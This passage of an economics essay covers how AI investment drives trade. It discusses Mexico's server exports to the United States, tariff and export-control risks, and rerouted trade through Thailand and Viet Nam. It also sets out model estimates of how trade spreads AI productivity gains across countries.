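Mexico depends on American customers to buy its servers and on Asian suppliers for the parts, as the El Imparcial column *México exporta más servidores, pero sigue dependiendo de EE.UU* (2026) points out. The final buyers are a handful of companies that build data centers. The WTO estimates that spending on AI-related products made up about 70 percent of investment growth in North America in the first three quarters of 2025.

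Trade policy has so far favored these exports. Chips and data transmission equipment are exempt from most of the new tariffs of 2025. American imports of AI-enabling goods grew by 38.3 percent that year, while all other imports fell by 1.2 percent. But the exemption could end. El Financiero's *México rompe récord y exporta 419 mil millones de dólares a EU* (2026) reports that Mexico exported a record $419 billion to the United States in eight months, during a review of the two countries' trade agreement with Canada. La República's *La IA dispara las exportaciones mexicanas de tecnología avanzada a Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that Washington wants to depend less on Mexico and Canada. Tariffs on servers would give American buyers a reason to move assembly to the United States, and robots would make that cheaper.

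Thailand and Viet Nam face a different trade risk, because some of their new exports to the United States may be rerouted Chinese goods, which stricter American rules on a product's origin would stop. American imports from China fell by 29 percent in 2025, while the United States bought much more from both countries. Many of the economies that sold more to the United States also imported more from China. Research with data up to 2024 suggests that rerouting replaced only a small part of the lost direct trade between the United States and China, so most of the Thai and Vietnamese gain is probably real.

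Under US export controls, an assembly plant or data center that needs advanced American chips can operate only if the US government allows the chips to be shipped there. Hubs that re-export many goods are the most exposed, because American officials may suspect that chips are passing through them to China.

A fall in AI investment would hurt Mexico most directly, since the servers it exports have few uses outside data centers. If computer exports returned to their level of early 2025, Mexico would lose the 0.5 to 1.6 percent of GDP it gained. That loss would be far smaller than the drop in exports because Mexico would also import fewer parts. Malaysian chip packagers and Vietnamese electronics plants could sell more to makers of phones and cars, though probably at lower prices. Countries that had built power plants for data centers would have to find other customers or charge households for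 the unused capacity.

Predictions of a slowdown have been wrong so far. In March 2026, the WTO's chief economist expected AI infrastructure to support trade less that year (Staiger 2026). By October, trade in chips and data center goods was up 67 percent, and the WTO had raised its forecast for growth in world goods trade in 2026 from 1.9 to 3.9 percent. The WTO still lists a slowdown in AI investment among the main risks.

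### When trade spreads the gains from AI

Trade also affects who gains from using AI. Filippucci and colleagues put productivity gains for each industry, calculated much as Acemoglu does, into a model of trade between 76 countries. They divide the effect on each country's real income into three parts:

- Domestic gains, from cheaper goods and services made at home.
- Foreign gains, from cheaper imports when other countries adopt AI.
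- A competitiveness effect, positive or negative, as customers switch between suppliers in different countries.

A country gains from AI abroad when it imports services that AI makes cheaper, such as finance and software. These gains are worth about 1 to 1.5 percent of income over the decade in Mexico and Colombia, more than half of their total benefit from AI.

Trade concentrates the gains from AI when a country sells products that its competitors now make more cheaply. In the model, fast adopters win customers while Mexico and Colombia lose them, and these losses cancel a large part of what the two countries save on imports. Exporters of oil and other commodities are also vulnerable, because buyers switch easily to the cheapest supplier.

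Filippucci and colleagues estimate what a country would gain from other countries' AI alone by assuming, for one country at a time, that it adopts none while everyone else does. The typical OECD country then gains only about 0.03 percentage points of income growth a year. Israel and Britain, which export a lot of software or financial services, each lose about a quarter of their expected gain through weaker competitiveness. India is similar in this respect, since the most exposed industries make up nearly 30 percent of its exports.

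With normal adoption, AI adds 0.03 to 0.2 points a year in Mexico and Colombia, depending on the scenario, and 0.05 to 0.25 in Indonesia and South Africa. The figure for India and China is 0.4 to 1, assuming high adoption. The estimates for Latin America are uncertain because the adoption rates come from a statistical model. Learning from American suppliers could triple the productivity gain in some Latin American countries, but only if know-how spreads much more strongly than past research on innovation suggests.

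The model uses trade patterns from 2019 and excludes the production of AI and the growth of trade in chips and other equipment. It therefore omits the server boom, the most visible effect of AI on Mexico so far. If using AI adds 0.1 points a year, Mexico would need about five years to match the low estimate of what servers added in one year.

In the long run, AI adoption could matter more than hardware exports. If every country used AI as much as the United States does, even the countries that benefit least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, or roughly 7 percent over a decade. That is more than four times the high estimate for Mexico's servers, and the gain would not depend on American companies continuing to build data centers at the present rate.
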